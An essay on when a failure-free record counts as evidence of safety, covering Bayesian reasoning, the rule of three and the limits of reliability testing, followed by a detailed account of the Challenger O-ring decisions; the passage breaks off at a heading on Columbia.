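# Clean Records as Proof of Safety: Challenger, Thalidomide, the 737 MAX and Claims That AI Models Lack Dangerous Capabilities

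## When a record without failures is evidence of safety

A clean record is a history of use or testing in which nobody has observed the feared harm. Engineers, drug makers and regulators have long offered such records as evidence that a technology is safe. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make a similar argument when they report that their tests of a new model found no dangerous ability. The argument sometimes holds. Biologists have been splicing DNA between organisms since the 1970s, and the epidemics some of them initially feared have not happened. But the argument has also failed badly. NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Doctors prescribed the sedative thalidomide for years before anyone connected it with birth defects. Boeing's 737 MAX, the newest version of a trusted airliner, crashed twice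 within five months.

A good argument from a clean record can read exactly like a bad one. They differ mostly in a few probabilities.

### Absence as evidence

A record without failures can be evidence of safety without proving it. The usual reply to anyone who argues from a clean record is "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but Cook (2011) points out that this would be correct if it ended in "proof of absence" instead. Nobody has seen a dodo in three centuries, which is very good evidence, though not proof, that there are none. Biologists reasoned the same way about the coelacanth, a fish they knew only from fossils and believed extinct for 65 million years, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. The lack of sightings was much weaker evidence in that case, because a fish in deep water is easier to miss than a large flightless bird on a small inhabited island.

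Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on that difference. Let H be the hypothesis that a hazard exists, and suppose that inspectors look for it and come back with nothing. Then:

odds of H after the search = odds of H before the search × P(no finding | H) / P(no finding | not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an empty search if the hazard is real divided by its probability if the hazard is not. When the inspectors raise no false alarms, the denominator is 1. The numerator is 1 − d, where d is the detection power, the probability that they would have noticed the hazard if it were there. An empty search therefore multiplies the odds of a hazard by 1 − d.

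Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a bridge has a hidden crack, which is odds of 1 to 4. An ultrasonic inspection that catches 95% of such cracks finds nothing. The odds shrink to a twentieth of their earlier value, and the probability of a crack falls to 1.2%. If the engineer had instead sent someone to look for cracks while walking along the deck, which catches one crack in ten, finding nothing would have multiplied the odds by 0.9 and lowered the probability only to 18.4%. Either inspector could truthfully write "no cracks found" in the log. It would take about 29 walks to match the evidence from one ultrasonic scan, provided that each walk had an independent chance of spotting the crack. Repeating the walk would provide no evidence about a crack on the underside, which can't be seen from the deck.

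Some clinical trials are unlikely to detect a difference between treatments even if one exists. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) criticized doctors for calling trials "negative" when the difference between two treatments was not statistically significant. One such trial compared a drug, octreotide, with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding veins. A sample-size calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the trial had 100. It had a 5% chance of producing a significant result if the difference the researchers cared about was real and, by the usual convention, the same chance if there was no difference. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the result alone gave no evidence either way. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments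 were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

This mistake can do serious harm. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment, mostly with the drug streptokinase, after heart attacks. Only five had statistically significant results. When other researchers pooled the trials, they found that the treatment cut mortality by 22%, but doctors had meanwhile been slow to see its value.

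Whether absence is evidence even in principle is a question that philosophers have argued over. Elliott Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, held that nobody can take the slogan literally. Sober relies on the law of likelihood, according to which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Write e for a find and h for the hypothesis it would support. The chances of finding and of not finding add up to one, so

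P(e | h) > P(e | not h) exactly when P(not e | h) < P(not e | not h).

If a search could have supported a hypothesis, it must count against that hypothesis, at least a little, when it finds nothing. Sober charitably interprets people who say "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as meaning that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence.

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts the algebra but proposes that absence is evidence without being *objective* evidence. In the paper's example, an expedition digs for the fossil of a form intermediate between two species. If no such animal ever lived, the expedition will certainly not find one. If it did live, the chance of finding nothing depends on its habitat and habits, how readily its remains fossilized, and where the expedition dug, and scientists will disagree about all of these. They can agree that an empty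 search is evidence against the animal's existence without agreeing on how strong that evidence is. A successful dig avoids this problem because nobody can dig up an animal that never existed, so one fossil settles the matter however small the chance of finding it was. Strevens admits that this reading has a harsh consequence, since a fruitless search would never count as scientific evidence unless it was exhaustive, and allows that the doctrine may go a little too far.

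For questions of safety, Sober's point is the more basic one, and Strevens does not contest it. But Strevens is right about the practical difficulty, which is that the weight of an empty search depends on d, and d is often a guess. Safety inspectors can often estimate d by slipping cracked parts in among the sound ones and counting how many the inspection catches, whereas palaeontologists cannot bury an intermediate form and see whether the expedition finds it. Such a test removes most of the worry about objectivity. Without one, two sensible people can draw different conclusions from the same clean record.

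### The rule of three

Many hazards strike only now and then, and the question about them is how often. Suppose that each flight, dose or attempt fails with probability p, independently of the rest. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The number n is the exposure, the denominator of the failure rate. A clean record counts against any value of p that would have made so long a run of successes surprising, and statisticians commonly draw the line for "surprising" at 5%:

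(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failure is about 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure bound the rate at about 1%. The approximation is slightly too high for short records. After ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for n above 30. The paper was written for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Even at smaller n, the rule is accurate enough to show that the shuttle's 24 successful flights, taken alone, were compatible with losing one flight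 in eight.

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) made the rule familiar in medicine. Its main example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make tissue visible in a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no such reactions. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. Even if the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Lowering the bound to the old agent's level would take 2,000 patients with no serious reactions.

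The 1.8% bound is a rate of harm that the data fail to exclude, not an estimate of the new agent's risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also argue that the rule ignores existing knowledge. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior (a distribution of belief about p before the data arrive) and updates it with the data. When the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Even among priors that statisticians regard as neutral, the upper 95% figure after 167 clean patients ranges from nearly zero to 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that uses what radiologists already know. They centre it on the old agent's risk of 0.15% and allow a 5% chance that the new risk exceeds 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper figure is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives.

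Most of that large gain comes from the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one, and from a prior that puts most of its weight very close to zero. The 167 patients alone did not produce it, since their results would probably have looked the same with the old agent. If chemists have good reason to expect the resemblance, the lower figure is the better one. Otherwise, it rests on an unsupported assumption.

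Winkler and colleagues' second complaint is that the rule-of-three bound is not always cautious. It arose when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that she was ill. Using their best estimate of that rate gives 5.3%, so the bound made the illness look less likely. An upper bound on a failure rate is cautious only when assuming a higher rate makes the decision safer.

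### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The rule of three also gives the number of trials needed to show that a failure rate is below a given figure, which is 3 divided by that figure, all completed without a failure. For a rate of one in a hundred, that means 300 trials, which some fields can run in an afternoon. The failure rates that society demands of aircraft are so low that running enough trials is not feasible.

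The standard figure in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. As Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain, the number is not absurdly strict. It corresponds to roughly a one in ten chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The difficulty is in knowing that a system meets it. Suppose that software has run for a time t₀ without failing and that the observer started with no opinion about its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of its running for a further time t without failure is

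t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When the future period t is as long as the observed period t₀, the probability of no failure is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand, and a one in ten chance of running for another nine thousand. Testers would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

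Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy should expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. Running ten thousand copies side by side would shorten the wait to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. One failure is also not enough to distinguish the target rate from one ten times worse with small chances of error in either direction. That test has to run until three failures, which takes 342 years with ten thousand copies.

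Butler and Finelli give an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely, because the number of inputs tested matters, not the length of time. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot easily go through inputs faster than real use does. But a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 months of testing. The same point matters to AI developers, who can put thousands of test questions to a model in the time one user takes to think of a few. Butler and Finelli doubt that the exception helps much in their own field, because slow systems tend to do more work per input and a person or program must check every answer.

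Littlewood and Strigini show that testers get diminishing returns when they try to establish safety faster by finding faults, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. In data from one command-and-control system, testers had to run the program for 22 times its average time to failure to see the first 40 failures. By the 130th failure, the multiple was 70. Frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain, so each new fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

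Extremely reliable systems do exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were only by operating very many copies. Before a system has such a record, confidence in it has to rest on other evidence. With a bridge, engineers have a well-tested theory of loads and can build for more stress than traffic will ever apply. They have much less basis for confidence in software, because it fails on odd combinations of events rather than under a rising load. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must in effect believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

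The conclusion has held up. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with these techniques. One alternative is to design systems that don't need ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time of the 1993 paper told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which forced them to add separate protection that did not depend on the software.

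### Four conditions for trusting a clean record

The calculations above rest on assumptions that a real record may not satisfy. A clean record is good evidence of safety when the system had enough exposure for failures to occur, any failures would probably have been detected, past conditions were like the ones to come, and nobody has changed the system since.

Exposure is easy to overstate because it should include only occasions on which the harm could have occurred. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, for example, acts only when something else has gone wrong. If a plant has run for ten years and needed the system twice, the exposure is two demands. Trials also have to be independent. A hundred flights in the same mild weather provide little evidence about a fault that appears only in the cold.

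Poor detection reduces the effective number of trials. If a failure happens with probability p and is noticed with probability d, the chance of a noticed failure in each trial is p × d. The upper bound on p after n clean trials is then 3/(n × d), and there is no bound if d is zero. For example, if observers would have caught only a tenth of failures, 300 clean trials bound the failure rate at 10% rather than 1%.

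A record without failures is sound evidence about future use under similar conditions. Littlewood and Strigini describe prediction from test results as a sophisticated form of extrapolation, which works when the test inputs are a fair statistical sample of what the system will meet in use. They point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one computing site than at another, and that no one knows how to convert a record from one environment into a prediction for a different one.

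The requirement that people most often break with good intentions is that the system stay the same. A repair after a failure can introduce a new fault, although most mathematical models of software reliability assume that repairs only improve the system. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make things. The only direct way to regain confidence is another long run without trouble. In physical structures too, strengthening one part can shift strain onto another that nobody designed to bear it. The need for exposure therefore conflicts with the need for an unchanged system, because exposure takes time to build up and engineers keep improving the product during that time.

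In practice people cite the clean record of an older or similar system as evidence that a new one is safe. This is reasonable when the changes are small and each version stays in service long enough to build up its own record. But the argument needs a measure of how similar two systems are, and Littlewood and Strigini write that for software "no such measure exists". They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and they leave the question open. Even if the two are similar, a few past successes provide only limited assurance. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed n times out of n should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful products, that leaves a one in twelve chance that the eleventh falls short.

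### Nobody looked, nothing turned up, or something nearly happened

"There have been no accidents" can describe three different situations, and people often switch between them without noticing.

A record may show no failures because nobody has looked for them. Strevens sets aside at the outset the fossil expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the site, since everyone agrees that its empty crates are no evidence about fossils. In public life it is harder to tell when nobody has looked. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all. Their topical examples of the phrase, in August 1995, included a suggested link between cot deaths and antimony in mattresses, and the possible spread of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) from cows. Seven months later the British government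 announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new and fatal brain disease in people, while a later expert inquiry found no case against the mattresses.

A record without failures is evidence of safety when people looked for failures and found none, as in the octreotide trial and the ultrasonic scan of the bridge. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard and how often people looked, so a report of an empty result is incomplete without some estimate of detection power and exposure.

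A near miss is an event that departs from what the design expected but stops short of the feared harm, such as when a seal leaks and a second seal holds. People can take near misses as proof of a comfortable margin or as a warning, and simple arithmetic helps to choose between these readings. Suppose there were 300 trials with no accident, but in 12 of them the first barrier failed and the second held. The upper bound on the accident rate is still about 1%, but there is less reason to believe that the rate is far below that. Before the near misses, an optimist could suppose that the first barrier almost never fails. It turns out to fail about 4% of the time, so safety depends on the second barrier. The second barrier has been needed only 12 times, and 12 successes are compatible with its failing 22% of the times it is needed. Counting all 300 trials as tests of the second barrier overstates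 its exposure by a factor of 25.

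## Challenger: successful flights with damaged O-rings

The space shuttle's booster rockets had near misses of this kind for more than four years. Each joint in a booster had two seals, and engineers who took the boosters apart after a flight repeatedly found the first seal burned. Every shuttle still returned safely, and managers treated each return as a reason to expect the next flight to be safe too. On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

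### A joint based on the Titan rocket

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol made for NASA. Crews at the launch site stacked each booster's steel segments, connecting them at what engineers called field joints. At each joint, a rim on one segment fitted into a U-shaped channel on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, lay in grooves around the joint to close the remaining gap, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. When the motor lit, the rising pressure would push the putty against the air trapped behind it, and the air would force the first, or primary, O-ring into the gap. The secondary O-ring was there in case the primary failed to seal.

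The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings, but it damaged them in two ways. Erosion occurred when a jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and burned away part of a ring. Blow-by occurred when gas got past a ring before it had sealed, leaving soot on the far side. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, considered blow-by much more serious because gas flowing around an unsealed ring removes the rubber far faster.

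*An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter in the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, is the fullest history of the joint. Thiokol took the basic design from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with one of the best records of any solid-fuel rocket. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together and held back much of the gas, so the single O-ring did not normally take the full pressure, as the shuttle's O-rings did on every flight. The shuttle's O-rings were also made of several pieces of rubber glued together, while the Titan's were moulded in one piece. Adding a second O-ring as a backup also required a longer rim, which bent more easily under pressure.

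In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the gap in the joint, but the gap opened by up to 0.052 inch. This movement, called joint rotation, could lift the secondary O-ring off the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and NASA kept the design.

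### How damaged seals became a reason to fly

The first eroded O-ring came back from the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Gas had burned 0.053 inch into it, the deepest erosion found in a field joint before the Challenger accident. Nobody raised it at the review that cleared the next flight.

NASA had classed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning its complete failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. By 1982, further tests had convinced managers at Marshall that the secondary O-ring was unreliable once the motor reached 40% of its maximum pressure. In December they removed the R, for "redundancy", from the classification. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so the shuttle now needed a waiver to fly. Headquarters granted it on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. L. Michael Weeks, who signed it, told the commission that people had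 thought of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

The waiver relied partly on the Titan's record, since the official justification described the shuttle's joint as basically the same. A National Academies committee that later audited NASA's procedures found that people used justifications like this one to accept designs as they stood, with little effort to remove the hazard. Managers also kept assuming that the secondary O-ring would usually work, although NASA had formally decided not to count on it. Glynn Lunney, a former shuttle programme manager who had dealt with the waiver, testified that he had expected two working seals unless the parts had an unlucky combination of dimensions. Rogers asked whether any experience supported this, and Lunney said he knew of none.

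O-ring erosion was uncommon until flight 41-B, in February 1984, when engineers found it in two joints. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed. NASA relied on that margin of under 6% to approve the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Marshall recorded in its file on the problem that no remedial action was necessary.

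George Morefield, the chief engineer of United Space Boosters, brought up the Titan at a review that March. In a memo the next day, he noted that the Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints with no failure, but he did not infer from this that the shuttle's joint was safe. He thought it was more likely to fail than the Titan's, especially since its second seal might not always work, and he asked NASA to set up a panel to study the putty. The Titan's record also supported his caution. By the rule of three, a thousand joints without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate per joint. A shuttle had six field joints, so even if they had been identical to the Titan's, a joint could have failed on as many as one shuttle flight in 56 and still been consistent with that record.

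Damage became much more common in 1984, and one suspected cause was a change to a safety check. Before launch, technicians pumped air into the space between the O-rings to confirm that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure in the field joints from 50 or 100 pounds per square inch to 200. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and these holes let in jets of gas. The field joints had one problem in the first nine flights, but they had problems on more than half of the flights after the change. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as NASA raised the pressure in stages. Both organisations knew of the likely connection but kept the higher pressure because it made the check more reliable. The early flights were therefore weaker evidence about the later ones, because the joints were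 no longer prepared in the same way.

Flight 51-C, in January 1985, launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas blew past the primary O-rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them, and for the first time a secondary O-ring showed signs of heat. Thiokol told NASA that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that it could happen again on the next flight, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". It also noted that Florida had just had the worst temperature change in its history, which made a repeat seem unlikely. By the time of the review at NASA headquarters, Thiokol's 18 pages of analysis had been reduced to one. That page did not mention temperature, and it listed "redundancy" as a reason for accepting the risk, although NASA had removed redundancy from the joint's classification two years earlier.

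Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. A booster joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that its primary O-ring had never sealed. The ring had lost 0.171 inch of rubber, nearly twice the calculated maximum of 0.090 inch. Only the secondary O-ring, which was also eroded, had held the gas in. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the commission that the calculated maximum had applied only to a ring that sealed. He placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which formally barred it from flying until someone resolved the problem or showed that it would not recur.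 He then waived the constraint for the next six flights and for Challenger's final flight. He reasoned that the leak check on that nozzle had missed a faulty ring because the pressure was too low, and that a check at the higher pressure would catch one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, objected that if the erosion analysis was wrong for the nozzle joints, it was suspect for the field joints too.

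Boisjoly had made a similar point in writing on July 31, 1985, when he warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. Three weeks later, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters. In their slides, they called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to continue flying.

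### What 24 successful flights could show

The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

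The 24 flights before Challenger provided little evidence for choosing between these estimates. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or 79%, if the risk was the engineers' 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was the managers' 1 in 100,000. Someone who began with even odds between the two figures would still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those flights. The rule-of-three bound of about 12% was above both estimates. The loss of the next shuttle, however, was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' estimate than on the managers'.

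Other rockets provided much better evidence. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. A shuttle had two boosters, so a failure rate of 1 in 50 per rocket meant about a 1 in 25 chance of a booster failure on each flight. At that rate, the chance of 24 flights in a row without one would still have been 38%.

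NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

He also pointed out that a vehicle with a 1 in 100,000 risk should have had an almost unbroken run of uneventful flights. The shuttle's flights had been full of trouble. No shuttle had been lost before Challenger, but the burned O-rings were also evidence about the risk, and that evidence was hard to reconcile with the managers' figure.

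Officials treated the same damage as evidence of safety. They noted that the erosion on flight 51-C had reached a third of the ring's radius, while in tests a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that this misused the term. Engineers design a bridge to bear three times the expected load to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the materials. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. The design has failed because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. No one understood the O-ring erosion well enough to rule out erosion three times as deep the next time.

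Thiokol's formula for the maximum erosion did little to fill that gap. It assumed that the amount of rubber lost depended only on the heat of the gas jet, raised to the power 0.58, an exponent found by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible even if the rest of the formula was right. The strength of the jet also depended on unpredictable holes in the putty.

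Feynman found a related problem in the shuttle's main engines, where blades in the fuel pump turbines kept cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, counts a cracked blade as a failure. NASA began to count only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA reasoned that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but NASA had produced its clean record partly by changing what counted as a failure.

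### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might drop to 18°F overnight. They prepared charts and presented them to NASA by telephone that evening. The account in the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* comes largely from the testimony of people on the call.

Boisjoly argued that cold O-rings would be harder and take longer to seal. He later compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, the vice-president whom Boisjoly had warned in July, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Someone replied that blow-by had also occurred on flight 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly said he had inspected the parts from both flights and the damage from the colder flight was much worse.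 When NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy recalled arguing that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. But none of those flights had launched with O-rings below 53°F, so they gave NASA no experience with a launch at about 31°F.

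The managers had some evidence of their own. In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed quickly enough, but the tests used a laboratory fixture rather than a real joint. Mulloy claimed that the motor was qualified for the cold, because the requirement of at least 40°F applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which he said was 55°F. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, called this reading asinine, because so large a mass of fuel would barely cool even if the air around it fell to 100 below zero.

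Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves. When the call resumed, Thiokol described the evidence as inconclusive and recommended launching. Neither Mulloy nor his superior at Marshall told the two officials above them in the launch chain about the dispute.

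Lund had trouble explaining the reversal afterwards. He said that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That night the engineers tried to show that it was not, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Feynman suggested to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, since five of the joints held even on the flight that killed the crew. Under a rule that stops a launch only when failure is certain, a seal that fails one time in ten would always be cleared to fly.

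### The missing flights

Participants in the call discussed whether past O-ring damage was related to temperature. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the data they discussed, along with the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The data are plotted as seven points, one for each flight with damaged O-rings in its field joints. The coldest flight had the most damaged rings, but the warmest of the seven, 61-A, had two. The points form a rough U, and the participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry wonders whether they would have read the plot correctly if 61-A had had just one damaged ring.

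The plot left out every flight without damage because people thought those flights showed nothing about the effect of temperature. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights whose boosters engineers could inspect. The boosters from one other flight were lost at sea.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged field-joint O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

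All 16 flights without O-ring damage had launched at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 250. A class exercise from Montana State University fits a straight line to the full data and gives a similar probability, 1 in 200, that so strong a trend would arise by chance. Analysing only the flights with damage leads to a very different conclusion.

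The damaged flights could show only that damage was possible over a range of temperatures. Estimating how often it happened at each temperature required counting the undamaged flights too. Engineers had taken those joints apart and inspected them, so they would almost certainly have noticed any damage. Finding none on 16 of 19 warm flights was strong evidence that warm O-rings usually came through unharmed, and therefore a warning against flying in the cold.

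Using the full record, Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. *Synthetic Priors* (2026), a later reanalysis, estimates the probability of a less severe event, damage to at least one primary O-ring, at 31°F. The estimate is 87% with a starting assumption based on engineers' beliefs and 99% with one that favours no particular answer.

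These are extrapolations to 22 degrees below the coldest flight, by people who knew how the story ended. It is also a long way from a damaged ring to a lost shuttle. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* breaks that distance into steps, as an illustration of how NASA could have reasoned before the launch. At 31°F, the estimated probability of erosion in any one primary O-ring was 0.95, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Given erosion, there was a 0.29 chance of blow-by. Given both, there was a 0.29 chance that the gas would also erode the secondary O-ring, a figure based on two cases in seven. Let q be the probability that an eroded secondary O-ring then fails. Multiplying the steps gives about 0.079q for one joint, and for a shuttle with six field joints

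P(at least one joint fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.079q)⁶.

Nobody knew q, because no secondary O-ring had failed and very few had been put to the test. If q was a quarter, the formula gives 11%, and the committee's 90% interval runs from 1% to 12%. If Boisjoly's "jump ball" meant a half, the formula gives about 22%. The committee wrote that NASA had nothing like a thousand successes to show that the backup would work. Its analysis also counts against part of the commission's explanation for the damage, because after allowing for temperature, the committee found no statistically significant effect of leak-check pressure on field-joint erosion.

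### Recklessness or honest mistake

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk "because they 'got away with it last time'". It blamed poor testing, a failure to analyse the flight history, and managers who did not report problems to their superiors. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He wrote that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". He suggested that managers may have wanted to keep government money coming in, or may have sincerely believed their estimate, in which case they had almost no idea what their engineers thought.

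The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the launch as a case of misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives she found an organisation that consistently followed its own procedures, and she came to think that the commission had misunderstood the technical language of the people it questioned. She called what had happened the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of anomalies as normal because no disaster follows them.

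In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why people did not recognize the warnings at the time. Some warnings were mixed. After the damage on flight 41-D, the next two flights came back with none, so people could believe the problem was under control. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, as with the record cold before 51-C. Still others had become routine, and damage that turned up on nearly every flight began to look normal. Schedule pressure discouraged long investigations of problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers depended on the booster team for their information, so each review tended to confirm the conclusion of the last.

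There is good evidence that the managers were sincere, as Vaughan argues. NASA grounded the shuttle for faults it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, and managers who knew that the boosters might kill a crew would have had little to gain by launching. Her account fits less well with the summer of 1985, when Boisjoly put the danger in writing, and with the teleconference, where experienced people noticed that the usual burden of proof had been reversed but went ahead anyway. Vaughan answers that the group had by then spent years building a shared belief that the seals were an acceptable risk, and that the engineers lacked the data to overturn it. She seems right about the managers' state of mind, but this does not make their inference from past flights any better, and NASA's own files contained the records of undamaged flights that would have helped Boisjoly.

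The drift was not inevitable either, since Feynman found none of it among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each new version as if it were a sceptical customer, and treated any error it found as very serious even though no flight had been at stake. Only about six such errors had turned up. Some managers had begun to suggest that NASA could cut back on the testing because the record was so good. Feynman urged them not to, because even small changes to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

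### Columbia

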